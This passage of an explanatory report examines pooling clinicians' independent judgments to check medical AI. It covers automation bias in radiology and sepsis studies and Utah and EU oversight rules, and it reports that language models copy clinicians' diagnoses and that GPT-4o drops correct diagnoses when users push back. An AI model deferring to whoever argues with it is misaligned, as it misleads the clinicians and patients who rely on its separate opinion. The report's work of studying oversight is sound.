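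In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) measured how much the doses chosen by 19 of these physicians varied before they saw the AI's. On average, a physician's fluid dose was 217 ml an hour away from the group's average. If their differences were unrelated, the average of five physicians would typically still be about 217/√5 = 97 ml an hour away. A check that flagged the AI's dose whenever it differed from the average of five physicians by at least 100 ml an hour would therefore often flag a dose that exactly matched the whole group's average.

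In these cases, pooling a few physicians' doses would probably have worked better for the vasopressor than for fluids. Physicians' vasopressor doses were typically 0.04 micrograms per kg per minute from the group's average. Their final doses were also about 0.04 from the AI's safe recommendations but 0.30 from its unsafe ones, so a pool could have exposed the extreme errors. Pooled fluid doses would have been much less informative, because physicians' final doses were about as far from the AI's safe recommendations (171 ml an hour) as from its unsafe ones (155 ml an hour).

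The experiment also favours any check based on majority opinion. The researchers designed the unsafe doses to seem inappropriate to most clinicians, so most members of a pool would object to them almost by definition. But a sepsis AI is meant to improve on usual care, and will sometimes recommend an unusual dose that is better for the patient. A pool can show that such a dose is unusual, but not whether it is harmful.

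### Improving on poor advice

Doctors can accept a treatment plan, reject it or change part of it. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, with 228 American critical-care physicians and six complex cases based on real patients. For each case, the physicians chose among 14 to 16 combinations of fluids, diuretics and vasopressors. Five experienced specialists had rated every option, and the researchers counted the highest-rated ones as the best treatments.

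| Advice from the AI | Physicians chose a best treatment | Expected if they had always followed the AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did much better than the AI. They also did somewhat better than physicians without advice, but that difference could have been due to chance. Much of their advantage over the AI probably came from their own knowledge.

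The physicians caught at least 36% of the AI's errors. The AI's recommendation was wrong in 68.2% of decisions. Even if the physicians were right every time the AI was right, they must also have been right in another 24.5% of all decisions, where the AI was wrong, and 24.5/68.2 = 36%.

Physicians often adapted the AI's advice, for instance by accepting its plan for fluids but changing the vasopressor. When the recommendation was poor, physicians who chose a plan close to it were much more likely to be right than those who chose a very different one. One physician reported spending more time on the patient because it felt as if someone were watching. A hospital that recorded only whether physicians accepted or rejected the AI's plan would miss the corrections they made by adapting it.

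The AI was unusually weak on these cases. In records of 6,928 other patients, following its recommendations was associated with better outcomes than the treatment doctors had given. That advantage disappeared in several groups of complex patients, and the researchers chose complex cases for the experiment.

The 56.3% describes individual decisions, not pooled ones. Physicians without advice made 225 decisions, about 38 per case, and chose an average of 7.7 different treatments for each patient. Because the inferior choices were spread over so many treatments, a vote might often pick a best treatment. But averages across cases could hide some in which most physicians preferred the same inferior one.

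The physicians' answers are public, so someone could draw groups from those 225 decisions and compare each group's vote with the AI's answers. The test would favour the groups, because the reference standard also pooled clinicians' judgments. It was the median of five specialists' ratings, except for 28 of the 88 options, where the specialists differed widely and had to agree on a rating by discussion.

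### Insulin algorithms beside many doctors

Insulin studies come close to making the missing comparison because an algorithm and a group of doctors review the same patients' data. In *Adjusting insulin doses in patients with type 1 diabetes*, Nimri, Dassau and colleagues (2018) asked 26 physicians to adjust the insulin pump settings of 15 patients. Each physician reviewed three weeks of data and could change three settings: the background supply of insulin, the dose for a given amount of carbohydrate and the dose for correcting high blood sugar. An algorithm called Advisor Pro did the same.

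For each hour of the day, the researchers checked whether two physicians agreed on giving more insulin, less or the same amount. Depending on the setting, they agreed only 41% to 46% of the time, and in 9.5% to 12% of comparisons one wanted more insulin and the other less. Even within the same centre, physicians agreed about half the time. Advisor Pro agreed with individual physicians about as often as they agreed with one another.

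This doesn't show how the algorithm compares with a pool. Suppose that for every decision about background insulin, 50% of physicians want a change in one direction, 38% want no change and 12% want a change in the other direction. Two physicians chosen at random would agree 0.50² + 0.38² + 0.12² = 41% of the time and want opposite changes 12% of the time, as in the study. An algorithm that always chose the most popular answer would agree with individual physicians 50% of the time. Advisor Pro agreed with them 41.5% of the time, which suggests that it is more like one extra physician than a majority vote, although real decisions vary more than in this example.

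Later studies found much the same. In *Adjustment of insulin pump settings in Type 1 diabetes management*, Nimri, Oron and colleagues tested Advisor Pro again, comparing it with 17 physicians from 11 countries. When physicians changed the background insulin, the size of their changes differed from one another's by an average of 17.1 percentage points and from the algorithm's by 11.7 points. *Comparison of Insulin Dose Adjustments Made by Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support Systems* (2022) describes a similar test with 20 physicians and 17 patients who injected insulin. The algorithm's changes were similar in direction to the physicians' but consistently smaller.

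Small changes are less likely to cause a sudden drop in blood sugar, but they may take longer to correct a bad dose. None of these three studies measured which recommendations would have been better for patients. Several researchers on the 2018 study worked for Advisor Pro's maker or owned its stock.

Trials can answer that question for insulin because its effects on blood sugar appear quickly. *Transparency and Validity of Artificial Intelligence Applications in Pediatric Diabetes* summarises a 2020 trial of 108 patients aged 10 to 21, in which an AI guided insulin doses for half the patients and physicians guided doses for the rest. Over six months, the AI kept blood sugar in the target range about as well as the physicians did, with fewer severe adverse events. The Chinese hospital trial described earlier had a similar result, and Ying and colleagues report no severe episodes of low blood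 sugar in either group. Neither trial tested doses based on several physicians' pooled answers.

### Has anyone tested a pool against a prescribing AI?

No published study appears to have combined clinicians' independent prescriptions by a fixed rule and compared the result with an AI's recommendations for the same patients. The antibiotic study pooled prescribers but had no AI. The sepsis and insulin studies had an AI and many clinicians, but analysed the clinicians one at a time or in pairs. When a study did use a panel's combined opinion, as the sepsis experiment did, it used that opinion as the reference standard, so it could not test whether the panel was right.

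Averaging clinicians' judgments has revealed a possible problem in how developers train sepsis AI. Many programs learn to predict when a patient will meet a definition of sepsis called Sepsis-3. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians reviewed eight real cases and chose when to start antibiotics. On average, they would have started 7.0 hours before the patient met the definition. An AI that predicted that moment perfectly could still prompt treatment hours later than clinicians wanted.

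All eight patients had sepsis, so the survey doesn't show how often the same clinicians would have unnecessarily treated patients without it. But it suggests a way to use pooling without having several clinicians review every prescription. Before training an AI, developers could ask a large group of clinicians to judge a few cases, to check whether the AI would be trained to predict the right thing.

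## What makes clinicians' judgments stop being independent?

Clinicians can't catch an AI's error if they have already adopted it, and it takes surprisingly little copying to ruin a vote. Suppose three clinicians, each right 75% of the time, vote on a yes-or-no question that the AI has answered wrongly. If they haven't seen the AI's answer and their errors are unrelated, the majority is right 84% of the time. Now suppose they see it first, and each adopts it with probability a. A clinician is then right only by not copying and also judging the case correctly, so

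chance that each clinician is right = 0.75(1 − a).

Once *a* exceeds one third, this falls below one half, and a majority vote is worse than one of the same clinicians deciding alone. For the last column below, we assume that the AI is right 85% of the time and that clinicians copy its right and wrong answers equally often.

| Chance of copying the AI | Each clinician right when the AI is wrong | Majority of three right when the AI is wrong | Majority's overall accuracy |
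|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 84% | 84.4% |
| 10% | 68% | 75% | 85.3% |
| 20% | 60% | 65% | 85.9% |
| 33% | 50% | 50% | 86.2% |
| 50% | 38% | 32% | 86.1% |

If clinicians copy the AI's answer just 10% of the time, three who have seen it are no better at catching its errors than one who hasn't. Their overall accuracy still goes up, because they also copy the AI when it is right. Hospital staff who tracked only accuracy would therefore think the pool was improving even as it got worse at catching the AI's errors.

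The table assumes that each clinician decides separately whether to copy the AI. If each wrong answer instead persuades either all three clinicians or none, then at a copying rate of one third the majority is right 56% of the time, compared with 50% when they decide separately. But the vote then offers no protection against the errors that persuade all three.

### How often do clinicians copy a wrong answer?

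*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the mammogram experiment mentioned at the start. In it, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

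These results allow a rough estimate of how often readers copy the suggestion. Suppose a reader copies it with probability a and otherwise judges independently with accuracy p. The reader is then right with probability p + (1 − p)a when the suggestion is right and p(1 − a) when it is wrong. The difference is a, so the drop in accuracy between right and wrong suggestions equals the copying rate.

| Radiologists' experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong | Implied copying rate | At least two of three right when it was wrong |
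|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 60% | 10% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57% | 15% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 37% | 43% |

Even the most experienced group copied the AI's wrong suggestions more than a third of the time. This estimate assumes that the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were no harder than the others. Nobody can check that assumption from the results because, as Diagnostic Imaging notes, the researchers did not test the radiologists without AI. Users might also quickly lose trust in a real product that was wrong 30% of the time. They might trust a product that was wrong 1% of the time more than the radiologists trusted the AI in the study, and its rare errors would then be harder to catch.

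Clinicians can copy an AI's answer without consciously deciding to. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports on a study that tracked radiologists' eye movements. When the AI missed a cancer, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, and they looked at the cancer less often and for less time. Telling readers to think critically about the AI's answer may not help much if the answer has already changed where they look.

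Experience sometimes protects readers completely from an AI's mistakes. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging blood vessels on 20 brain scans. Inexperienced readers called 63% of scans unremarkable without the AI, but only 23% when it raised a false alarm. Very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable in both cases. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, but together with the mammogram results they suggest that a pool of junior staff is the most vulnerable to AI errors.

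#### Wrong advice from language models

Training physicians to use AI doesn't solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. All of them could consult GPT-4o's recommendations on six written cases, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three cases.

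The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time when the recommendations were error-free and 76.1% of the time when those for three cases contained planted errors, a difference of 18.3 percentage points after adjustment. If the errors affected only those three cases, accuracy on them fell by about 37 points.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured copying more directly in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Forty-six physicians in dermatology, nearly all of them past residency, each answered 16 questions alone. They then saw a language model's answer with its sources and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 instances, the physician was right at first and the model was wrong. The physician gave up the right answer in 17 of these (35%), just above the threshold of one third. If three clinicians who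 were right 75% of the time on their own gave up right answers at that rate, their majority would catch 48% of the AI's errors instead of 84%.

Physicians gave up 15 of 23 right answers when they thought a source supported the model's wrong one, but only 2 of 25 when they thought no source did. Physicians already inclined to accept the model's answer may have judged its sources more generously, so the sources may not explain the whole difference. Still, a misleading source is the same for everyone who reads it, so it is likely to fool several members of a pool at once.

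The physicians were selective about following the model. They switched answers 64% of the time when they were wrong and the model was right, nearly twice as often as when they were right and the model was wrong. But they still gave up too many right answers for their pooled judgments to remain a useful check on the model.

#### Copying or making the same mistake?

Clinicians can agree with a wrong AI without copying it. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists read samples with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and the pathologist agreed with its mistake in 93 of those. In 81 of the 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. In the other 12, the pathologist had changed from a right diagnosis to the AI's wrong one.

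Most of this agreement therefore came from cases that were hard for both the pathologists and the AI, and hiding the AI's answer would not have prevented it. Unaided pathologists were right in at most 39 of the 120 readings, so a majority vote would probably have failed on most of these cases too. But the 12 changes are at least 31% of the readings in which the pathologist could have been misled. That rate is close to the one Chanda and colleagues found, though some of the changes may reflect ordinary inconsistency between two readings of the same sample.

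### Does it help to form a view first?

Having clinicians commit to an answer before they see the AI's keeps their first answer independent, but it may do little to keep their final answer independent.

*Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) tested both orders with PULSE, a diagnostic system that searches the medical literature. The 82 cases were of rare hormonal disorders, and PULSE's first diagnosis was right in 47 of them. Five junior specialists diagnosed every case alone, then again after seeing PULSE's answers. Three other junior specialists and three residents saw PULSE's answers with each case from the start.

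The specialists who had formed a view first ended up closer to the AI. The correlation between their final diagnoses and PULSE's was between 0.72 and 0.88, compared with 0.29 to 0.60 for the specialists who saw everything at once and 0.39 to 0.75 for the residents. The reported shares of right and wrong answers imply the following ranges for individual doctors:

| When doctors saw PULSE's answer | Final diagnosis right where PULSE was wrong (35 cases) | Final diagnosis wrong where PULSE was right (47 cases) |
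|---|---|---|
| After forming a view | 0–3 | 4–10 |
| Alongside the case | 3–14 | 6–20 |

Doctors who judged first caught almost none of the AI's errors in their final answers, although they also rejected less of its good advice. This is surprising if people tend to defend their first answers, but the cases were hard, which may explain it. Junior specialists working alone were right only about 35% of the time, so they had good reason to defer to PULSE. Doctors who judged first also saw each case twice, and the AI's answer was the main change the second time. The comparison is too weak to show that judging first makes people copy more, because there were so few doctors and each group had different ones.

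A larger trial found little difference in accuracy between physicians who saw an AI's analysis before giving their own and those who saw it after. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, assigned 70 American physicians to one order or the other, using a customised GPT-4. Physicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's analysis first and 82% when they saw it second, compared with 75% without AI. The three-point difference was not statistically significant, though the trial could reliably detect only gaps of about ten points or more.

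For a hospital that wants a check on the AI, having clinicians judge before they see its recommendation is useful mainly because it leaves an independent answer on record. The hospital has to store that answer and pool it, even if the clinician later revises it. If it pools the revised answers instead, the result will largely repeat the AI's own recommendation.

### The AI can copy the clinician

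The AI can also copy the physicians. When Everett and colleagues' physicians went first, they pasted their own diagnoses into the system along with the case. The researchers had instructed the AI to analyse the case independently before considering the physician's views. But in a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of a physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the AI had received them, and 3% when it hadn't.

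*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) studied this effect in 21 configurations of eight language models. The researchers ran 61 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* 20 times each under three conditions. The model saw the case alone, with an expert's reasoning, or with misleading reasoning. The expert's list of possible diagnoses included the right one. For the misleading version, the researchers removed the right diagnosis and replaced the expert's proposed next steps with ones an inexperienced doctor might suggest. They told the models not to mimic the clinician.

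Expert reasoning made all 21 configurations more likely to list the right diagnosis, by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Part of that gain probably came from models repeating the answer, since it was on the list they had read. Misleading reasoning lowered the rate by 5.4 points on average, but GPT-4o lost 29.8 points and Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed. Most of the seven configurations without a significant loss did more reasoning before answering, so the newest models may be less affected by misleading diagnoses.

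Models may still repeat bad plans. Of the misleading next steps that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal, GPT-4o repeated 78% in at least one of its 20 runs, and Gemini 3 Pro at its higher reasoning setting repeated 11%. Keeping only the steps that a model proposed in more than half of its runs cut the average share repeated across all configurations from 32% to 5%, but it also discarded about a fifth of the helpful steps that models had picked up from the experts.

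An AI that has read a clinician's note is not an independent vote. This can cause a tie-breaker procedure to miss many more errors, because a second clinician reviews a case only when the first clinician and the AI disagree. Suppose the first clinician is right 75% of the time and the AI is right 85% of the time, with unrelated errors. In 1,000 cases, the clinician makes 250 errors, and the AI makes the same error in about 38 of them, which go unreviewed. If the AI has read the clinician's answer and copies it half the time, the number of unreviewed errors rises to about 144.

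Lopez and colleagues also had simulated clinicians argue with the models. When GPT-4o had chosen the right diagnosis, a plausible argument for a wrong one changed its answer 97% of the time. GPT-5's reasoning versions abandoned a right diagnosis only 6% to 7% of the time, but they also accepted a correct argument only 26% to 28% of the time. Models like these, which rarely change their answers, are more useful for a separate opinion than for discussion.

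The researchers recommend asking easily swayed models for their diagnosis before telling them the clinician's. This takes some care in a hospital, because the AI may read the whole medical record, which often contains an earlier doctor's working diagnosis. Stating that the clinician was unsure also helped three models recover most or all of the accuracy they had lost to misleading reasoning, without reducing the benefit of expert reasoning. But this doesn't show whether the AI would have reached the same answer by itself.

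### Slower ways to lose independence

Clinicians who never see the hospital AI's recommendation may have asked another AI about the same patient. According to the consultancy EY, the American Medical Association reported in 2026 that 72% of clinicians use AI in their practice, up from 38% in 2023. If several clinicians in a pool ask the same chatbot, they can all repeat its mistake in their votes. Using different chatbots only partly prevents this, because language models tend to give the same wrong diagnoses, as Zöller and colleagues found.

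This kind of dependence is hard to spot from clinicians' error rates. Suppose two clinicians are each right 75% of the time without consulting an AI, and their errors are unrelated to each other and to those of an AI that is right 85% of the time. Both clinicians are wrong in 6.3% of cases, and the AI is also wrong in 15% of those. If each clinician instead copies the AI a third of the time, both are wrong in 6.1% of cases, but the AI is also wrong in 61% of those. The clinicians share about as many errors as before, but most of these errors now occur when the AI is wrong and they are needed to catch its mistake.

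AI can also distort a pool that gives more weight to confident members. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiology residents why they revised their assessments of mammograms after seeing an AI's output. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment. A vote weighted by confidence would count that trust as extra evidence from the image.

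Colleagues can mislead one another as well. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labelled as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made participants less accurate under either label. Hiding the AI's answer is therefore not enough to keep judgments independent if clinicians can see each other's answers. Seniority makes this worse, because if two junior doctors always side with the consultant, all three votes reflect only the consultant's opinion.

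Secrecy can't undo the effects of shared training or restore skills that clinicians have lost. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced it to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards.

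The study was not randomised, so changes in the patients or the workload may explain part of the drop. But if the loss of skill is real, it weakens a pool even when every member judges alone. For example, if each clinician's accuracy falls from 75% to 69%, a three-person majority's accuracy falls from 84% to 77%. The majority would be even less accurate if all the clinicians had stopped noticing the same kind of growth because the AI usually marked it for them.

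### When does it help to exchange opinions?

In some experiments, clinicians improved by seeing what others thought, which is a serious argument against keeping judgments separate. For *Experimental evidence for structured information–sharing networks reducing medical errors*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2023) recruited 2,941 clinicians through a phone app and ran 84 trials using seven written cases that often cause errors. In each trial, 40 clinicians answered three times, estimating a patient's risk, such as the chance of a serious heart problem within six weeks, and choosing a treatment.

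In 56 trials, the app linked each clinician to four anonymous colleagues. Before the second and third answers, it showed the average of those colleagues' risk estimates but not the treatments they had chosen. In the other 28 trials, clinicians reconsidered the case alone.

| | Reconsidered alone | Saw colleagues' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy of risk estimates | 2.5 points | 5.0 points |
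| Gain in share choosing the right treatment | 4.3 points | 7.3 points |
| Right treatment among the quarter with the worst first estimates | 25% to 32% | 23% to 35% |

The clinicians whose first estimates were worst improved the most. Those with the best first estimates became about three points less accurate whether or not they saw colleagues' estimates, so seeing worse estimates doesn't seem to have done them much extra harm.

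Centola and colleagues attribute the improvement to clinicians with accurate estimates revising them less than the others did. Suppose a patient's true risk is 16%, and two clinicians estimate 18% and 60%. If neither sees the other's estimate, their average is 39%. If they do see them, the first might move a tenth of the way towards the second, to about 22%, while the second moves halfway towards the first, to 39%. The average is then about 31%, which is closer to the truth. But if the second clinician moves only a tenth of the way and the first moves halfway, the average rises to about 47%.

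Letting clinicians see each other's judgments may also reduce a bias they share, which pooling separate judgments can't do. In *The reduction of race and gender bias in clinical treatment recommendations* (Centola, Guilbeault and colleagues, 2021), 840 clinicians watched a video of a patient with chest pain, played by either a white man or a Black woman. Both actors followed the same script. At first, 22% of clinicians who saw the man recommended the guideline treatment, compared with 14% of those who saw the woman. After clinicians saw colleagues' risk estimates, the figure for the woman rose to 27%, and the difference between the two patients was no longer significant. Clinicians who reconsidered alone showed no significant change.

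That is a real improvement for these patients, but 73% of clinicians still chose something else for the woman, so a majority vote would have failed after the exchange as well as before it. The lack of a significant difference at the end is also weak evidence that the bias had disappeared, because there were only seven trials.

Neither experiment compared exchange with pooling first estimates without any exchange. The control groups show what individuals do when they think again, but not how accurate the median of their first estimates would have been. The data from the 2023 experiment are public, so someone could make that comparison.

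Until then, exchanging judgments looks better when clinicians go on to treat their own patients, because it improves the decisions they make. It should also work better when one member has noticed something the others missed, provided that members can share more than numbers. The design of the network matters in both cases. Centola and colleagues kept participants anonymous and gave each the same number of contacts, whereas hospital networks often centre on senior doctors, whose mistakes can then spread widely.

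Silent pooling is safer for checking an AI because a network can spread the AI's error to people who never saw its answer. If one of a clinician's four contacts has replaced an estimate of 18% with the AI's wrong figure of 60%, the average the clinician sees rises by 10.5 percentage points. The first round of Centola's design avoids this problem if nobody has consulted an AI beforehand. A hospital could compare those first answers with the AI's and still let the clinicians exchange estimates afterwards.

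## How could a pooled check be built into the oversight of medical AI?

Most rules for medical AI require only that one person can check its output and overrule it. Utah comes closest to requiring a pool. State guidance there says that two physicians must approve the early prescriptions of an AI that starts patients on new drugs. But the physicians see what the AI has written before they approve or reject it, so their judgments are not independent of it. A hospital that wants several clinicians to answer before seeing the AI's recommendation has to arrange that itself.

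### What the rules require now

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" AI systems, which include many medical devices, so that people can oversee them in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. One competent clinician can meet all of these requirements.

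The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, though the law can exempt police and border authorities. This gives each person a veto, but it isn't pooling in the sense used here because they know what the system answered.

Neither duty applies yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and the National Law Review reports that the amendment moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including biometric ones, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The start date for medical devices is now 2 August 2028, according to *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a briefing by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

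In the United States, Congress has exempted some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on it. The exemption excludes software that analyses medical images, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains, so programs that read mammograms don't qualify.

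The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. It now intends to be lenient towards software that gives a single recommendation where only one is "clinically appropriate". The agency doesn't define that phrase, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). If a pool of five clinicians who haven't seen the software's answer choose three different treatments, a developer can hardly maintain that only one is appropriate. Agreement would be weaker evidence that only one is, because clinicians can share a bad habit.

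"Independently" has a weaker meaning in this law than in a pool. It means that one professional can examine the software's reasons, usually after reading its answer. The exemption does not require a second clinician.

#### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah lets companies test AI under temporary agreements that relax state licensing rules. State and federal laws don't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived those requirements and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (2026) reports that three pilots approved since then could eventually provide care plans and drugs without human review.

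In one pilot, an AI from the company Nolla Health diagnoses mild acne in adults and prescribes skin treatments. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of oversight. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made until the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes stricter rules, under which two independent Utah-licensed physicians must approve every prescription in the first stage of such pilots. A company can apply to move on once physicians agree with its AI at least 95% of the time and the AI has missed none of its "hard stops", the rules that exclude patients such as pregnant women. Physicians then review prescriptions weekly after the fact, and later audit at least 10%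 each month.

According to the official account, Utah requires more than one clinician per medical decision, but only at the start. The office doesn't explain "independent", which could mean that the physicians don't confer or that they don't work for the company.

The pilots that only renew existing prescriptions use one physician. Under Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), a physician checks each renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review each renewal after it reaches the pharmacy. They then review 5% to 10% of all renewals each month.

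In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The state refused, noting in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. It added that any disagreement between the physician and the AI gets a further review and a risk score.

To advance, companies must show that physicians rarely disagree with their AI. Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric prescriptions, needs more than 98% agreement to leave the first stage and 99% to leave the second, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*.

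High agreement means little if the physicians have already seen the AI's decision. If an AI is wrong 5% of the time and physicians notice only a fifth of its errors, they will agree with it 99% of the time. But if physicians answer a yes-or-no question without seeing the AI's decision and are right 90% of the time, they would agree with a perfect AI only 90% of the time, so it would fail all of these thresholds. A regulator therefore needs to know who was right when the physicians and the AI disagreed.

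### Four places for a pool

Each use of a pool needs its own rules, set before anyone judges a case. The arrangements below are one reasonable set.

| | Who judges | What they see | How their answers combine | What triggers action | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Five clinicians from several hospitals, none employed by the developer | What the AI sees, without its answer | Majority or median | The AI makes serious errors that the pool avoids | The developer for the test, the hospital for adopting the AI |
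| Live disagreements | One colleague, or three for dangerous treatments | The current record, without either earlier answer | The colleague decides, or the panel follows a rule chosen by harm | The clinician and the AI differ by more than a set margin | The clinician who signs the order |
| Audits of agreed cases | Three clinicians from another team | The record as it stood at the time, without the decision | One objection leads to a discussion | Confirmed errors exceed a set limit | The hospital's head of patient safety |
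| Suspected drift | Three clinicians who don't know when each case occurred | Old and new cases, mixed together | Majority or median | The AI matches the panel less often on new cases | The head of patient safety, who can suspend the AI |

#### Testing before release

Pooling clinicians' judgments on the same case can show which of an AI's errors clinicians would have avoided, which is hard to learn from one clinician per case. Doctronic's proposal to Utah cites a study of 500 online urgent-care visits, in which the AI's first diagnosis matched the clinician's 81% of the time. Experts judged the AI's answer better in 36.1% of the mismatches. Where the AI's answer was worse, the study can't show whether most clinicians would have done better or only the one who saw the patient. The study also tested diagnosis, whereas the pilot covers prescription renewals.

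A more relevant test would give five physicians the same renewal requests as the AI and include some planted dangers, such as a second drug that interacts badly with the first. Without planted cases, a test may contain too few errors to be informative. Even if physicians find no serious errors in 250 patients, the AI's true rate of serious errors could be as high as 1.2%, because at that rate it would still have a 5% chance of making none.

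Doctronic's original list had more than 160 drugs, so 250 patients would have averaged fewer than two per drug. Utah has since tightened the rule to require 250 prescriptions for each group of drugs before that group can move to lighter review. The state also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms.

#### When the clinician and the AI disagree

A hospital can use the tie-breaker procedure for live decisions. Disagreements about yes-or-no questions are easy to spot. For a dose, the hospital has to decide how large a difference counts as a disagreement, and a narrow margin would send a colleague many cases that reflect only ordinary variation among prescribers.

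The clinician who signs the order should be free to overrule the tie-breaker if they record a reason. Otherwise they would be responsible for a treatment they believe is wrong. The hospital can log each override and later check how the patient did.

#### Auditing the cases where they agree

The tie-breaker procedure misses errors that the first clinician and the AI share, so the hospital has to look for them by sampling cases where the two agreed.

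If 2% of agreed cases are wrong, the chance that a random sample of 150 contains no errors is 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 5%. The sample therefore has a 95% chance of containing at least one. But the auditors also have to recognise it, and a clinician and an AI have already failed to. If auditors recognise a wrong answer with probability s, then

chance of finding at least one error = 1 − (1 − 0.02s)¹⁵⁰.

| Share of errors the auditors recognise | Chance of finding at least one in 150 cases | Cases needed for a 95% chance | Highest error rate compatible with finding none in 150 |
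|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 149 | 2.0% |
| 60% | 84% | 249 | 3.3% |
| 30% | 59% | 498 | 6.6% |

If a hospital's auditors recognise 30% of errors, they could check 150 agreed cases and find nothing wrong even if about one agreed case in 15 were wrong. The hospital can estimate the share of errors its auditors miss by planting known errors in the sample, though planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

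A majority vote is a poor rule for catching wrong answers. Suppose three auditors each recognise 30% of wrong answers and object to 5% of right ones, and their errors are unrelated. A sample of 150 answers should contain about three wrong ones. On average, a majority vote would find 0.6 of them and raise one false alarm. If a single objection were enough to flag an answer, the auditors would find two of the three on average but raise 21 false alarms.

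Those false alarms are tolerable because an audit doesn't delay anyone's treatment. The auditors can meet to discuss the 23 flagged cases, look at test results that arrived after the decision, and work out which were real errors. They should judge the cases without knowing that a clinician and the AI had agreed, since knowing would give them a reason to agree too. Mixing in some cases where the two disagreed would hide the agreement.

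Small pilots need to audit a larger share of their prescriptions, because the size of the sample matters more than the percentage. Under Utah's 10% minimum, a pilot with 1,500 prescriptions a month would audit 150, but one with 300 would audit only 30. If 2% of the smaller pilot's prescriptions were wrong, its sample would have a slightly less than even chance of including an error.

#### Investigating drift

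An AI's accuracy can drift when its developer updates it, or when a hospital buys a new scanner or starts treating different patients. A change in how often clinicians disagree with the AI may be the earliest sign. If they usually disagree with 300 of its 1,000 daily recommendations, chance alone would rarely push the count below about 257 or above 343. Real counts vary more because the mix of patients changes, but a week of 360 disagreements a day would be worth investigating. A fall would be too, because it could mean that clinicians have started copying the AI.

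To find out why an AI's agreement with a panel of clinicians has fallen, the panel can judge cases from before and after the suspected change without knowing which are which. The hospital then compares the panel's answers with those the AI gave at the time. If panel members also disagree with one another more on the newer cases, the cases have probably become harder. If only the AI's agreement with the panel has fallen, the AI is the more likely cause.

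A hospital needs about 200 old cases and 200 new ones to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in agreement from 90% to 80%. If each judgment takes three minutes, three clinicians would spend a total of 60 hours judging these cases, so a hospital would run the check only with good reason. During the check, it could return to having a clinician approve every recommendation. Utah requires this approval in its acne pilot after a severe adverse event, which the company must report within 24 hours.

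### How much clinician time would it take?

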